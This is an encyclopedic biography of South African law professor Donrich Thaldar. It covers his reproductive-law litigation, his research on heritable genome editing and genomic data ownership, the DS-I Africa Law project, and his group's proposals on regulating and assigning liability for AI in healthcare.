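# Donrich Thaldar, South African professor of health and biotechnology law

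## Education, court practice and professorship

Donrich Thaldar is a South African lawyer and a professor of law at the University of KwaZulu-Natal in Durban. He works on the law of human reproduction, genetics and health data. He began working on artificial intelligence through medicine, with a 2020 research grant on AI in healthcare. In 2021 he and Meshandren Naidoo published a defence of South Africa's decision to grant a patent naming an AI system, DABUS, as the inventor. By then he had been writing about embryos and gametes (egg and sperm cells) for well over a decade and arguing cases about them in court for several years.

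### Training and posts

Thaldar earned his law degrees (BLC and LLB) and a master's in political policy studies at the University of Pretoria. LexisNexis' *Donrich W Thaldar* also lists a PhD from the University of Cape Town and a postgraduate diploma in strategy and innovation from Oxford. Until about 2016 he wrote and litigated as Donrich Willem Jordaan. His biographies do not mention the earlier name, but the degrees and court cases under the two names match.

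The early article *The boy and his microscope* gives a fair idea of how he reasons. In it, Jordaan (2009) asked whether a boy who looks at sperm under a microscope at home would break section 56(1) of the National Health Act, which allows people to use human gametes only for prescribed medical or dental purposes. He concluded that the boy would not, because common-law presumptions and human rights both favour the reading that leaves people free. At the time, Jordaan headed a policy studies unit at the University of Pretoria and ran the company Sylvean Biotech.

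The doctorate followed three years later. In *Medical biotechnology law in South Africa*, Jordaan (2012) examined the rules on embryo research, the use of gametes, therapy with a patient's own stem cells, and private stem cell banks. He assessed each set of rules against the country's human rights law, with particular attention to human dignity and legal certainty, and found three of the four inconsistent with that law.

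He practised at the Pretoria Bar as an advocate, a lawyer who specialises in arguing cases in court. *Donrich Thaldar*, a page from the Petrie-Flom Center, the Harvard health law centre where he was a visiting researcher in 2022, dates his academic career from 2017, although he held the Pretoria post in 2009. In Durban he chairs the Health Law and Ethics Research Interest Group. He has also kept a private practice in reproductive law, which his biographies call "reprolaw" and which covers fertility treatment, surrogacy, donors and embryos.

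In November 2024 DS-I Africa, a research consortium on health data science, credited him with more than 70 journal articles and 18 reported cases as counsel. He leads its legal project, DS-I Africa Law, with funding from the US National Institutes of Health. The author note in Thaldar (2025), a reply to a critic on genome editing, still describes him as a professor. According to an undated AcademicJobs profile, *DS-I Africa Nature Paper*, he teaches bioethics and professional legal training to law undergraduates and coordinates the master's programme in medical law.

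### AB and the genetic link

Much of Thaldar's court work rests on the Bill of Rights in South Africa's constitution. When a law limits one of those rights, the state must show that the limit is reasonable and justifiable. If it cannot, the court must declare the law invalid to the extent of the conflict. A High Court order declaring an Act of Parliament invalid takes effect only if the Constitutional Court confirms it, and Thaldar lost his first big case at that stage.

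A woman whom the courts call AB went through 18 cycles of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) between 2001 and 2011. Her own eggs proved unusable, her marriage ended, and she used both donor eggs and donor sperm for the last 14 cycles. Two pregnancies ended in miscarriage. Her doctor then suggested a surrogate mother, but section 294 of the Children's Act allows surrogacy only if at least one commissioning parent supplies a gamete. A single parent must therefore supply her own, which AB could not do. The law had allowed her to try to carry a child conceived from two donors herself, but did not allow a surrogate to carry one for her.

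Jordaan and a colleague, C Woodrow, represented AB and the Surrogacy Advisory Group, an association of lawyers and fertility professionals. They won *AB and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2015) in the Pretoria High Court. Judge Basson held that section 294 violated AB's rights to equality, dignity, reproductive autonomy, privacy and health care.

The phrase "designer children", which the Harvard biography uses for this case, goes back to the minister's defence. She argued that a single infertile person who commissioned a child with no genetic tie to her would be creating a "designer" child, against the public interest. Nobody in the case proposed to edit an embryo. The minister also said that AB could adopt, that the section prevented commercial surrogacy, and that a child has a right to know its genetic origins. The Centre for Child Law, a legal clinic, supported her on the last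 point and argued that donor-conceived children suffer when they cannot trace their origins. The Surrogacy Advisory Group replied that families with and without a genetic link have equal worth, and that the state bore the burden of justifying the rule.

On 29 November 2016, in *AB and Another v Minister of Social Development*, seven of the Constitutional Court's eleven judges refused to confirm the High Court's order, so section 294 remained in force. The court still ordered the minister to pay the applicants' costs. The law report of the hearing lists D Jordaan, with Woodrow, for the Surrogacy Advisory Group.

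In *Building a Progressive Reproductive Law in South Africa*, Thaldar (2023) called the judgment "a stunning display of post-truth jurisprudence". By his account, the applicants filed opinions from leading psychologists that a missing genetic link does not harm children, the minister eventually abandoned her own expert, and the Centre for Child Law had only two academic articles to counter the psychologists' opinions. Thaldar was counsel for the losing side, which may have biased his account, though four judges also dissented.

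Everyone in the case, including the dissenters, accepted that the interests of a child who does not yet exist can limit the rights of people who do. They disagreed about whether the rule at issue protected such a child from any real harm. The article's narrower point, which may matter more, builds on what they agreed on. Thaldar and his colleague Bonginkosi Shozi drew from it a principle they call "procreative non-maleficence": the state may forbid reproductive choices that would harm the future child, and should leave the rest to the parents. Thaldar also relies on the dissenters' view that the right to reproduce covers reproductive technology. The majority did not contradict this view, but because it comes from a dissent, it can persuade later courts without binding them.

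According to the Mail & Guardian, another applicant, KB, later challenged the rule, arguing that a genetic link between siblings should be enough, and Thaldar filed submissions in the case, which went as far as the Supreme Court of Appeal.

### Assisted dying, stored sperm and other cases

A week after AB, the Supreme Court of Appeal decided an assisted-dying case, *Minister of Justice and Correctional Services v Estate Stransham-Ford* (2016). Robert Stransham-Ford, an advocate dying of cancer, had asked the High Court to let a doctor end his life or give him the means to do it. The judge agreed on 30 April 2015, unaware that Stransham-Ford had died two hours earlier. The five appeal judges unanimously set the order aside, leaving the law of murder unchanged. They held that his claim had ended when he died, that the High Court judge had not properly examined the law, and that he had relied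 on an incorrect and restricted set of facts.

LexisNexis overstates Thaldar's role when it counts this among the cases in which he "served as legal counsel". Three other advocates represented the estate. Jordaan appeared for himself as one of five friends of the court, outsiders whom a court allows to make submissions. He joined only at the appeal stage and argued only in writing, while the other four also got to speak. His position is less clear, but he probably did not defend the order, at least not as it stood. The estate's lawyers first supported his admission and then withdrew their consent, and Judge Wallis of the Supreme Court of Appeal described only one friend of the court, the Centre for Applied Legal Studies, as defending the order.

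The biographies leave out Ex Parte KF2, a surrogacy case in which Thaldar was also counsel and which he ranks among the three most important in the field. A court had turned a couple down because their proposed surrogate, aged 20, had become a mother at 17 and never finished school. Their lawyers had three psychologists write objective criteria for judging a surrogate's suitability, then had a fourth assess the woman against them. The Johannesburg High Court accepted the criteria and the new report. It also asked whether each of the couple's four frozen embryos counted as the "child that is to be born", whose interests the Children's Act required it to consider. Counsel answered that the future child is an idea in the parents' minds, which exists whether or not they have any embryos, and the court adopted the substance of that answer. An embryo therefore has no interests for a court to weigh,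 though an act that would affect the eventual child still matters.

The posthumous conception case, NC v Aevitas Fertility Clinic, reached the Western Cape High Court in January 2018. NC's husband had stored sperm in 2013 before chemotherapy and had ticked a box on the clinic's form leaving it to her care. He died in 2017. The couple had always meant to use a surrogate because pregnancy would have endangered NC's life. Since the sperm was not meant for NC's own body, the regulations made the clinic its owner. Medical Brief reported that the clinic did not oppose her. The court declared that she had the right to use the sperm. Thaldar was counsel, apparently for the widow. The ruling established that a dead man's written consent is enough, but did not decide whether a widow could succeed without it. In April 2025 a Pretoria High Court judge who allowed another widow to use stored sperm criticised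 the ownership rule, admitting to "great difficulty" with the idea of owning reproductive material at all.

Thaldar's Petrie-Flom Center and LexisNexis biographies both list him as counsel in a 2020 case, South Africa's first on taking gametes from a comatose person. They are the only sources for this claim, and neither gives the parties, which side he represented or the result. The biographies also list him as counsel in QG v CS, a case on whether a sperm donor agreement is enforceable, which the Pretoria High Court decided on 17 June 2021. They don't give his client or the outcome in that case either.

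### The sex-selection challenge

Some South African clinics used to let patients choose the sex of an embryo. Regulations made in 2012 banned this, except to avoid a serious sex-linked genetic condition. Thaldar had been writing about embryo selection since at least 2003, and in a 2019 article he asked whether it was time to reconsider the ban. In 2020 the Surrogacy Advisory Group sued the minister of health, with Thaldar as its only counsel.

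His main argument relied on South Africa's abortion law. A woman may end a pregnancy in the first 12 weeks without giving a reason, and a blood test at about ten weeks can tell her the sex. A woman set on having a girl could therefore conceive, test, abort if the fetus was male, and try again, but she could not ask a clinic to select a female embryo before pregnancy. The applicant called this "a cynical paradox" because it steered women towards the more physically and psychologically harmful option. The minister answered that the right to bodily integrity covers a woman's own body, not an embryo in a laboratory dish.

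In *Surrogacy Advisory Group v Minister of Health* (2022), Acting Judge Du Plessis of the Pretoria High Court agreed with the applicant on that point. The judge reasoned that the constitution protects decisions about reproduction and does not limit this protection to embryos already in the womb. The judge also found that the ban infringed privacy, because the make-up of one's family belongs to the most personal part of life.

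Judge Du Plessis rejected the equality argument. Thaldar's side had argued that because a woman may pray for a son or consult a traditional healer to get one, banning only the scientific means of sex selection discriminated against people who believe in science. Du Plessis found that prayer could not be compared with a medical procedure whose outcome is nearly certain. The judge also rejected an analogy with choosing a partner of a certain race, and called sex selection "inherently sexist".

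The Petrie-Flom Center page calls the case a "successful legal challenge", and it was, on two of three grounds and with a delay. Du Plessis suspended the order for 12 months so that the government could attach conditions to sex selection, or ban it again with adequate reasons. The government did neither. The minister had still not amended the regulations in May 2024, which means that under the terms of the order the ban ended in July 2023. In March 2025 the Health Professions Council of South Africa dropped the matching prohibition from its ethical guidance. Strictly, the ban was not "statutory", because it was in ministerial regulations rather than an Act of Parliament, so the order did not need the confirmation that was refused in AB.

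Thaldar reads the judgment as holding that a woman's procreative freedom "outweighs other considerations". Du Plessis, the judge, was more guarded, writing that there might well be a good reason to limit the right to privacy here, "but none was before the court". The minister had mostly raised procedural objections and argued that new regulations were coming. The judgment leaves room for a narrower restriction, which a minister could plausibly defend with evidence, for example on sex ratios.

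The same case overturned a lesser rule that required a psychological evaluation even of couples using their own eggs and sperm. It also narrowed another that, read literally, forbade patients and donors to talk about their own treatment. Du Plessis interpreted that rule so that it no longer applied to them.

The Surrogacy Advisory Group's next challenge went badly. It grew out of *Ex Parte application of MCM and D* (2022), a Pretoria High Court case in which a couple wanted to create embryos before finding a surrogate. Thaldar took part as a friend of the court. Judge Van der Schyff read the regulations as allowing IVF only for a specific recipient, and noted that nobody had challenged that rule under the constitution. The group challenged it a month later, with Woodrow and Thaldar as counsel.

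The Pretoria High Court dismissed *Surrogacy Advisory Group NPC v Minister of Health* (2024) without reaching the merits. The group had failed to bring in the minister of social development, who is responsible for surrogacy law, and had not shown that it was genuinely acting in the public interest. It had also sued as a voluntary association, although it had been a registered non-profit company since August 2014. Judge Retief concluded that the association had not existed when it launched this case or when it launched the sex-selection case in 2020. The group's attorney blamed the mistake on old court papers reused as a template, but Retief rejected this explanation. She ordered the group to pay the minister's costs, although South African courts usually don't order this when someone loses a constitutional case against the state. She made no order about the 2022 judgment.

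## Research on genome editing, genetic data and health data law

### The legal case for heritable genome editing

Since 2020 Thaldar has argued that South Africa should regulate, not ban, heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that the change can pass to later generations. He did much of this work with Bonginkosi Shozi, whose doctorate at the University of KwaZulu-Natal was on gene editing, human rights and African values. In 2020 the two applied their principle of procreative non-maleficence, which concerns harm to the future child, to edited embryos. With three colleagues they also proposed five policy rules: regulate editing, hold it to the usual medical standard of safety and efficacy, leave room for some non-therapeutic uses, respect parents' choices and promote equal access.

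Whether current law allows any of this depends largely on section 57(1) of the National Health Act. Paragraph (a) forbids anyone to "manipulate any genetic material", including that of eggs, sperm and embryos. Paragraph (b) forbids "any activity", including embryo splitting and nuclear transfer, the method that produced Dolly the sheep. The subsection ends with the phrase "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being". If this phrase limits only (b), the Act bans all manipulation of genetic material, but if it limits both paragraphs, the Act bans only acts done for reproductive cloning.

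In *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, Thaldar, Soni and colleagues (2025) argue that the phrase limits both paragraph (a) and paragraph (b). In the printed Act, it sits on its own line, aligned with the opening words of the section rather than with paragraph (b). They add that "manipulate" ordinarily means to handle skilfully, so an unlimited paragraph (a) would outlaw DNA sequencing and IVF, which South Africa openly regulates. Parliament also passed the Act in 2003, when legislators were worried about cloning and nobody could practically edit an embryo.

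The second argument holds even if "manipulate" means only altering DNA, because an unlimited ban would still cover gene therapy on ordinary body cells. Such therapies are in trials in South Africa for conditions including haemophilia, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026).

Thaldar and his co-authors are less convincing on the word "cloning". They give it its scientific meaning, making a genetic copy of an existing person, which editing an embryo does not do. But section 57(6) of the Act defines it as manipulating genetic material to achieve the reproduction of a human being. Read literally, that could cover editing an embryo and implanting it. They mention the Act's definitions only in passing, as support for their narrow reading.

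Section 57(4) is a further obstacle because it lets the minister of health permit research on embryos up to 14 days old, and any trial meant to end in a birth would run far beyond that. The group argues that once a doctor transfers the edited embryo to the womb, the law treats it as part of the pregnant woman. The trial then becomes research on a human participant, which requires her consent and an ethics committee's approval. They compare it to an ultrasound study of a pregnancy, which nobody would call illegal embryo research. The comparison is imperfect because ultrasound researchers do nothing to the embryo beforehand, whereas the editing happens in a laboratory dish and is the purpose of the trial.

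The group also relies on the constitution, which protects freedom of scientific research and guarantees access to health care, including reproductive care. Thaldar and Michaela Steytler call the freedom of research a "Cinderella right" because courts have hardly used it. The group takes from the sex-selection judgment the rule that the state may not block a reproductive technology on contested moral grounds. It concludes that once editing is safe and effective, parents would be entitled to use it, even to make a child more intelligent or athletic. This conclusion goes well beyond the judgment, which left open that the state might have good reasons for a limit, and beyond what members of the public were willing to accept when the group consulted them.

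### The public deliberation

In *A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing*, Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues (2022) reported what they describe as the first public engagement study of the subject in Africa. In a deliberative study, participants learn about a topic and discuss it before they vote, so the result should reflect considered opinion more than a poll does.

Facebook advertisements drew 2,474 registrations, and 1,205 of the registrants were eligible. They studied material on genetics and then took an online exam, which they had to answer perfectly to pass. They could retake it, and some did so more than 100 times. Of the 127 who passed and agreed to take part, the researchers kept the 70 who had needed ten attempts or fewer. From these they picked 30, partly at random, to get a mix of race, gender, education, age and religion. One withdrew, and the remaining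 29 each received R1,800.

The group met on Zoom on three consecutive weekday evenings. The first evening covered preventing inherited conditions, the second immunity to infections and the third enhancement. Each evening the participants discussed the proposals in groups of about five, reported back to everyone, did the same in new groups and then voted. They also voted a week before the meetings and a week after. For each of 13 proposed uses they could answer "yes, always", "yes, subject to certain conditions" or "no, never".

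Thaldar, Townsend and colleagues (2021) set out the original plan, which had 15 questions, in *A virtual deliberative public engagement study on heritable genome editing*. After a pilot, the researchers merged some questions and separated tuberculosis (TB) from HIV. In a change that mattered later, they also began every question with the assumption that editing was safe and effective, whereas the plan had treated safety as one condition that participants might set.

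The table shows the share who answered "yes, always" for the uses on which the researchers reported both figures.

| Purpose of the edit | A week before | A week after |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent a serious inherited disease, such as sickle cell anaemia | 65% | 93% |
| Prevent deafness or blindness | 66% | 79% |
| Prevent Down's syndrome | 45% | 79% |
| Prevent a less serious disease, such as asthma | 24% | 38% |
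| Prevent albinism | 21% | 28% |
| Immunity to TB | 38% | 59% |
| Immunity to HIV | 41% | 59% |
| Immunity to flu or colds | 14% | 24% |

Only the rises for serious inherited disease, Down's syndrome and TB were statistically significant. Many others said yes with conditions. Most participants, for instance, would allow editing to prevent albinism if it came with campaigns against the stigma. By the end, just 7% opposed editing for immunity to TB and 17% for immunity to HIV. Opposition to editing for immunity to Covid-19 rose from 24% to 41%, and a small majority opposed it for flu and colds. Clear majorities rejected editing for talents, personality, sexual orientation or looks. Some argued that the child, not the parents, should shape such traits.

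TB and HIV kill tens of thousands of South Africans a year, which helps explain why immunity to them was so popular. But Thaldar's group calls heritable resistance to these infections speculative and technically remote.

The sample was small and self-selected. All 29 participants had volunteered to learn about genome editing, eight were atheists or agnostics in a mostly Christian country, and nobody was over 59. The researchers wrote that they were not generalizing the results to the population, but still concluded that "well informed, considered public opinion in South Africa" supported editing for sufficiently serious health conditions. They called for urgent revision of the ethics guidelines, which at the time prohibited even research on such editing.

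In *Public opinion survey on heritable human genome editing in South Africa*, Pillay and Thaldar (2026) concede that the earlier findings may not reflect the views of the wider public. They plan to survey 400 adults chosen to match the population, most of them with no preparation beyond optional videos. They will ask respondents what they would choose for their own child, what the law should allow, and what they take "safe and effective" to mean.

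### The dispute over the 2024 guidelines

The National Health Research Ethics Council, which sets the standards for South Africa's research ethics committees, revised its guidelines in May 2024. A new section allowed research on heritable editing if researchers had a compelling medical reason, the minister's permission and ethics approval, and kept to the 14-day rule. They also had to monitor any resulting children over the long term, so the section clearly covered research that could lead to births.

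Few people noticed the change to South Africa's research guidelines until September 2024. That month Katie Hasson of the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group that opposes heritable editing, told a conference in Pretoria that no country explicitly permitted such editing. According to Daily Maverick (2024), a South African scholar contradicted her by citing the guidelines. A month later, Baylis and Hasson (2024) warned in *South Africa amended its research guidelines* that the change had put the country on "an ethical precipice". Shozi, by then a fellow at Stanford, replied in an article carried by allAfrica that the guidelines merely acknowledged what South African law already allowed.

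The council's chair, Penelope Engel-Hills, disagreed with him. The Center for Genetics and Society's *South Africa Does Not Allow Heritable Human Genome Editing* quotes her November 2024 statement that neither the Act nor the guidelines legalised the technique for therapy. The council had nevertheless written rules for monitoring children created with it.

Jantina de Vries, a bioethicist at the University of Cape Town, called the Thaldar group's reading of the Act highly technical and said that most experts considered heritable editing unlawful. She also suspected that the group was preparing a lawsuit. In *Clarifying Misconceptions and Recentring the Debate on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025), Thaldar defended his reading and methods and responded to the suspicion about his motives. The suspicion is understandable, since he had written against the sex-selection ban before he argued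 the case against it in court, but a plan to sue would not make his reading of the Act wrong.

The geneticist Michèle Ramsay, De Vries and three others then criticised the group's position in the *South African Medical Journal*. They objected that participants in the public study were asked to assume that editing was safe, which nobody had shown, and doubted that participants understood what they were voting on. Thaldar, Soni and colleagues (2025) replied in *In defence of South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council guidelines*. On safety, they said that policy should be ready for future science and that the guidelines would not permit births while editing remained unsafe. On participants' understanding, they had a good answer in the exam and the geneticist on call during the discussions. They also conceded that no court had interpreted section 57(1) and that the council's consultation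 had been problematic.

Ramsay and her colleagues called the group's campaign "scientifically premature, ill-informed and dangerous". They argued that the layout of a statute could not settle whether a new practice was legal. They wrote that Parliament had not conceived of heritable editing but clearly intended that nobody should be born after genetic manipulation. They also accused the group of relying heavily on its own publications. Thaldar's side replied that nobody else in South Africa had published sustained, peer-reviewed work on the subject.

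Each side has also changed its view. Thaldar's group fairly points out that a 2020 global survey of the law by Baylis, Hasson and others, with De Vries as the South African collaborator, found no relevant South African law. But in 2022 Thaldar and colleagues wrote that the legal position on clinical use was "uncertain", which is hard to reconcile with their later confidence.

In December 2024 the Southern African Society of Human Genetics held a meeting of more than 115 people. Ramsay's group reports that participants overwhelmingly expressed concern about Thaldar's approach, and that council members present promised to amend the section. Thaldar and colleagues object that four of the five panellists soon co-authored the critical editorial, and that the organisers invited no defender of the guidelines to join them. By mid-2025 the council had replaced the whole section with a short promise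 of further consultation.

Thaldar's group blames the withdrawal on politics, misreadings of the law and the council itself, which had consulted only registered research ethics committees before adopting the section, leaving out geneticists, specialist legal researchers and the public. The group also acknowledges that the section never defined what level of safety was sufficient or what the minister should consider. Wider consultation began with a national dialogue in Pretoria in October 2026, where, according to Wits University, participants discussed whether heritable editing could ever be acceptable and what safeguards it would need.

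### Who owns a genome sequence

The second body of work concerns the data from sequencing a person's DNA. In *The multidimensional legal nature of personal genomic sequence data* (2022), Thaldar, Townsend and colleagues argue that three kinds of right apply to such data at once, whereas researchers usually discuss it as a matter of privacy. They compare the data to a photograph. One person can hold the copyright, another can own a print, and the person in the picture can still object to its sale if it is intimate.

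Suppose a woman gives a blood sample to a university laboratory, which sequences her genome and stores the file. The consent form does not mention ownership.

The law can treat the particular copy of a genetic sequence on the laboratory's system as property, but not the sequence in the abstract, just as a person can own a copy of a book but not its text. South African common law requires property to be useful and valuable, separate from other things, outside the human body and open to human control. The copy meets all four requirements. It belongs to nobody when it is created, and whoever takes control of an ownerless thing with the intention of owning it becomes its owner, which in this case is the laboratory.

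The woman keeps a privacy right over information about herself, which she cannot sell or lose. Under the Protection of Personal Information Act, which adds detail to this right, she can withdraw her consent or object to the use of her data, though the Act makes some exceptions for research. If the laboratory gives a copy of the data to another institution, that institution can own its copy but must still respect her rights.

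*Intellectual property.* The raw sequence is not a creation of the mind, so nobody gets copyright in it. If the laboratory compiles many genomes into a dataset, it gets copyright in the compilation. If it finds a use for a gene sequence, it may be able to patent that. It can also protect unpublished data as a trade secret, but not against the woman, who is free to have her genome sequenced elsewhere and publish it.

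Thaldar and his co-authors warn that a laboratory that believes nobody can own data will never intend to own a data file, so the file stays ownerless. If the laboratory then shares copies with foreign partners under a contract that ignores ownership, any partner can lawfully claim ownership of its copy.

The two sides could instead agree by contract who will own the data, but they may not be able to give ownership to the woman. The National Health Act makes it an offence for a tissue donor to receive a reward, and the paper leaves open whether ownership of the data would count as one.

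The argument is most open to attack on how the laboratory becomes the owner. The traditional rule requires physical control, and nobody can physically hold a file, least of all one on a cloud server. The authors reply that control through passwords and encryption keys should be enough, and note that the law already treats holding a shipping document as control of the goods it lists. This is a sensible update, but it would require the courts to develop the law, and the authors admit that it is uncertain which rule the courts would apply. That is hard to reconcile with their insistence that they are describing the law as it is, and that ownership of this data is a "legal fact".

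The outcome may also seem unfair, since the laboratory owns the data and the woman has only a right to restrict its use. The authors mention that Parliament could instead make individuals the first owners of their data, which they think would better fit the constitution's respect for personal autonomy, but they do not pursue the idea.

Supporters of "genomic sovereignty" regard Africans' genetic material and data as a national resource. *Regulating human genomic research in Africa* argues that treating a person's genome like minerals or water can offend individual dignity, and that the approach neglects privacy and scientific freedom. The ethics council's draft contract for sharing samples would appoint a "data steward" to protect the accompanying data. *Forcing a square into a circle* objects that the steward would have to protect even data that no longer identifies anyone, which privacy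 law does not cover.

### DS-I Africa Law

These questions become harder when data crosses borders, the main practical concern of Thaldar's largest project. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave the project a grant of R18 million, according to an October 2021 press report, *UKZN School of Law awarded R18 million in research funding*. Thaldar said he wanted to help policymakers bring the law closer to what Africans need and expect.

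DS-I Africa Law covers Cameroon, The Gambia, Ghana and Nigeria in West and Central Africa; Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda in East Africa; and Botswana, Malawi, South Africa and Zimbabwe in southern Africa. *Cross-border data sharing for research in Africa*, a 2025 paper from the project, explains that these twelve countries were chosen because they had all hosted projects of H3Africa, an earlier genomics programme, and had legislation available in English. The language requirement is practical, but it excludes most of French-speaking Africa and all of Portuguese-speaking Africa.

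The project has five themes:

- how people consent to the use of their data
- what rights individuals and communities have in genomic data
- the use of location data to track disease
- the sharing of data across borders
- the use of data as a basis for artificial intelligence

DS-I Africa adds a goal that runs through all of them, the "decolonization and Africanization" of the law, which means examining existing rules in the light of African legal philosophy. In 2023, Shozi and Thaldar took a similar approach to genome editing, using ubuntu, a philosophy of communal harmony, to argue for equality in how the state governs the technology. Anye Nyamnjoh of the University of Cape Town called that "ethics washing". The criticism concerned their genome-editing work, but DS-I Africa Law raises the same question of whether African philosophy changes its conclusions or only supports ones already reached.

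The project's most practical products are a set of country guides for scientists and a free chatbot, datalaw.bot, which Aliki Edgcumbe, a law lecturer at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, was instrumental in developing. A researcher in Kenya who wants to send patient data to a partner in Ghana, for example, can look up the rules in both countries. Africa Legal's *AI chatbot breaks legal barriers to health research* reports that the chatbot also tells users when they should consult a lawyer. Edgcumbe hopes that ethicists and lawyers will use it as well as scientists. The article relies on the developers' account and gives no figures on the chatbot's accuracy, though Thaldar warns in it that scientists who get the law wrong can face criminal penalties.

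The project's American funding became a risk in 2025. South Africa had historically received more direct NIH funding than any country except the United States, according to Spotlight's *SAMRC rolls out rescue grants* (2026), but the US government began disrupting that funding in January 2025. The University of KwaZulu-Natal had received five NIH grants worth $761,776 in 2024, according to Spotlight's *Fears grow for R800 million cut to US funding of medical research* (2025). According to allAfrica's *World's Largest Research Funder Lifts Ban On South Africa*, the NIH lifted a hold on payments for scores of existing South African grants in October 2025 and ended its ban on work with the country in 2026, nearly 18 months after imposing it. It is unclear whether the DS-I Africa Law grant was among those held up or restored.

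## From an AI healthcare grant to views on AI regulation

### The Facebook grant

Thaldar's project on artificial intelligence (AI) began with a small grant. In 2020 Facebook and the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), South Africa's statutory research agency, invited proposals from across Africa on AI, ethics and human rights. On 2 November the HSRC (2020) named eight winners. Thaldar's project was on AI in South African healthcare, while others were to study autonomous weapons, mobile lending in Kenya and city planning in Cairo.

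Facebook funded all eight projects with a total of US$200,000, an average of $25,000 each. Two of its employees sat on the seven-person board that reviewed the proposals, alongside one person from Google, two from the HSRC, one from the University of Pretoria and one from CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation. The grant is a poor explanation for Thaldar's later opposition to an AI-specific statute, although that position might well suit a company like Facebook. Since at least 2009, he had favoured reading laws in the way that leaves people free.

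He promised "practical, solution-driven recommendations" that South Africa could put into effect. HIV clinics in KwaZulu-Natal were already using Vantage, a machine-learning system that assessed their performance and recommended changes to staffing and operations.

### Five problems in healthcare

The University of KwaZulu-Natal held an online workshop on the subject in 2021. The recommendations followed in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2022), which Thaldar wrote with Shiniel Naidoo, Dane Bottomley, Meshandren Naidoo and Dusty-Lee Donnelly. They named five problems: outdated legislation, bias, the effect on health workers, liability for harm, and too little innovation within South Africa. They recommended a national policy framework covering all five. Members of the group proposed more detailed answers in other publications, though they gave some of the problems much more attention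 than others.

Medical devices show how the legislation is outdated. South African law treats software as a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The regulator reviews a device once, against fixed standards, but software that keeps learning may behave differently a year later. In *First Do No Harm*, Donnelly (2022) recommended oversight throughout a product's life. She pointed to an American proposal under which manufacturers would tell the regulator in advance what changes they expected and then monitor the software in use. She also wanted the Health Professions Council to reform its telemedicine guidelines, which require at least one practitioner to examine the patient in person and cannot accommodate an AI system as a partner in treatment.

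AI systems often learn from Western data, so they may be biased and work badly for African patients. In *A Comparative Analysis of the need for sui generis Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, a report from a later project that Thaldar co-led, Bottomley (2024) called for representative training data and for developers to disclose the logic of their algorithms. He also wanted the state to apply the constitution's ban on discrimination to AI. He conceded that people may not understand an algorithm even when its logic is disclosed.

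The group had less to offer health workers. In *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare*, Bottomley and Thaldar (2023) predicted that AI would let doctors concentrate on work that machines cannot yet do. This prediction doesn't help workers whose jobs consist of tasks that machines can already do.

To encourage innovation, Bottomley recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which a regulator exempts a company from certain rules so that it can test a product under supervision. Britain's financial regulator started the first in 2014, and about 40 jurisdictions have since adopted the idea. A sandbox could let a small South African company try out a diagnostic tool without first meeting every requirement for a finished product, while the regulator learned how the tool performed. Someone would still have to be held responsible if the tool injured a patient during the trial.

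### Who pays when AI harms a patient

Suppose a hospital's AI system misreads a scan because of an unforeseeable flaw, and a patient's cancer goes untreated even though the doctor checked the result with reasonable care. Under South African common law, a doctor is generally liable only for negligence, so the patient may receive no compensation.

Donnelly found that the other routes to compensation were not much better. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence, but it is hard to say that software "acted negligently" or that the doctor controlled it. The Consumer Protection Act makes suppliers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but gives them several defences. The Act does not cover goods supplied to the state, which is a serious gap for public hospitals. A large private hospital usually could not use it against the developer either, because companies with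 turnover above R2 million do not count as consumers.

She therefore proposed that Parliament consider compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which patients would not have to prove fault. Doctors and hospitals using the AI would be liable first, and Parliament would separately reform the liability of developers. She acknowledged that insurance might be prohibitively expensive, that doctors would carry an unfair burden if they could not recover the money from the developer, and that heavy liability for developers could discourage small local companies. Because many developers would be abroad, she also suggested a rule, modelled on a European proposal, that would apply South African law wherever the software came from.

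Bottomley and Thaldar were more doubtful about both parts of this scheme. They accepted that strict liability makes it easier for victims to claim, but worried about its economic effects and unjust damage to reputations. They thought an insurance scheme funded by developers could be expensive to run, and noted that insurers had no standards for assessing the risk. They also did not want to simply treat the doctor as responsible for whatever the AI did, because doctors might then avoid using it.

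They preferred reconciliation, in forums where the people involved would try to improve how healthcare uses AI rather than argue over blame. The 2022 policy paper cites three South African institutions that offer some alternative to suing the person responsible: the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which dealt with apartheid-era abuses; the state body that conciliates labour disputes; and the Road Accident Fund, which compensates people injured in crashes.

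Developers and doctors might well disclose more in reconciliation than in a lawsuit, since they would have less reason to hide mistakes. But reconciliation does not in itself pay for a patient's care. To compensate people, a forum for AI injuries would need a source of money, as the Road Accident Fund has. Donnelly's compulsory insurance would provide one, despite its costs.

### A survey of twelve countries

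In 2023 the group broadened its research from South Africa to the continent. Beverley Townsend of York Law School, who had worked with Thaldar on genome editing and genomic data, led a study of the twelve countries in DS-I Africa Law, his health data project. In *Mapping the regulatory landscape of AI in healthcare in Africa*, Townsend, Sihlahla and colleagues (2023) examined what rules, if any, these countries had for AI in healthcare.

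They conducted a scoping review, which charts what exists in a field without measuring how well it works. After testing their method on South Africa and Kenya, they searched government websites and legal databases for material on AI, data protection, digital health, consumer protection and intellectual property. They kept statutes, regulations, bills, published government policies and professional codes, removed duplicates and superseded documents, and analysed the remaining 118.

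None of the twelve countries had AI-specific legislation, and the researchers found none at the regional level either. Other laws applied, but they varied between countries. Nine countries had data protection statutes. Only South Africa, Kenya and Uganda included software in their definition of a medical device. Eleven made suppliers strictly liable for defective goods, but Malawi's law covered only tangible goods and so excluded software. Unusually, Rwanda also made the regulator that had approved a dangerous product liable for it.

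These counts cover the law as written. Donnelly, a co-author of the study, had already found that the available defences considerably weakened strict liability in South Africa, and the same may be true elsewhere. The researchers also left out anything not publicly available online and cautioned that the twelve countries did not represent Africa as a whole. They defined regulation as rules that a court can enforce, yet included policies and ethics codes that courts often cannot enforce, so the total of 118 is a poor measure of how much binding law there was.

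Townsend and colleagues concluded that these countries did regulate AI in healthcare, but that the regulation was fragmented and at an early stage. They recommended a mix of binding and non-binding rules, stricter where the risks were greater, that would protect rights and encourage innovation. They wrote that "general AI regulation remains necessary", but did not say that these recommendations required an AI statute.

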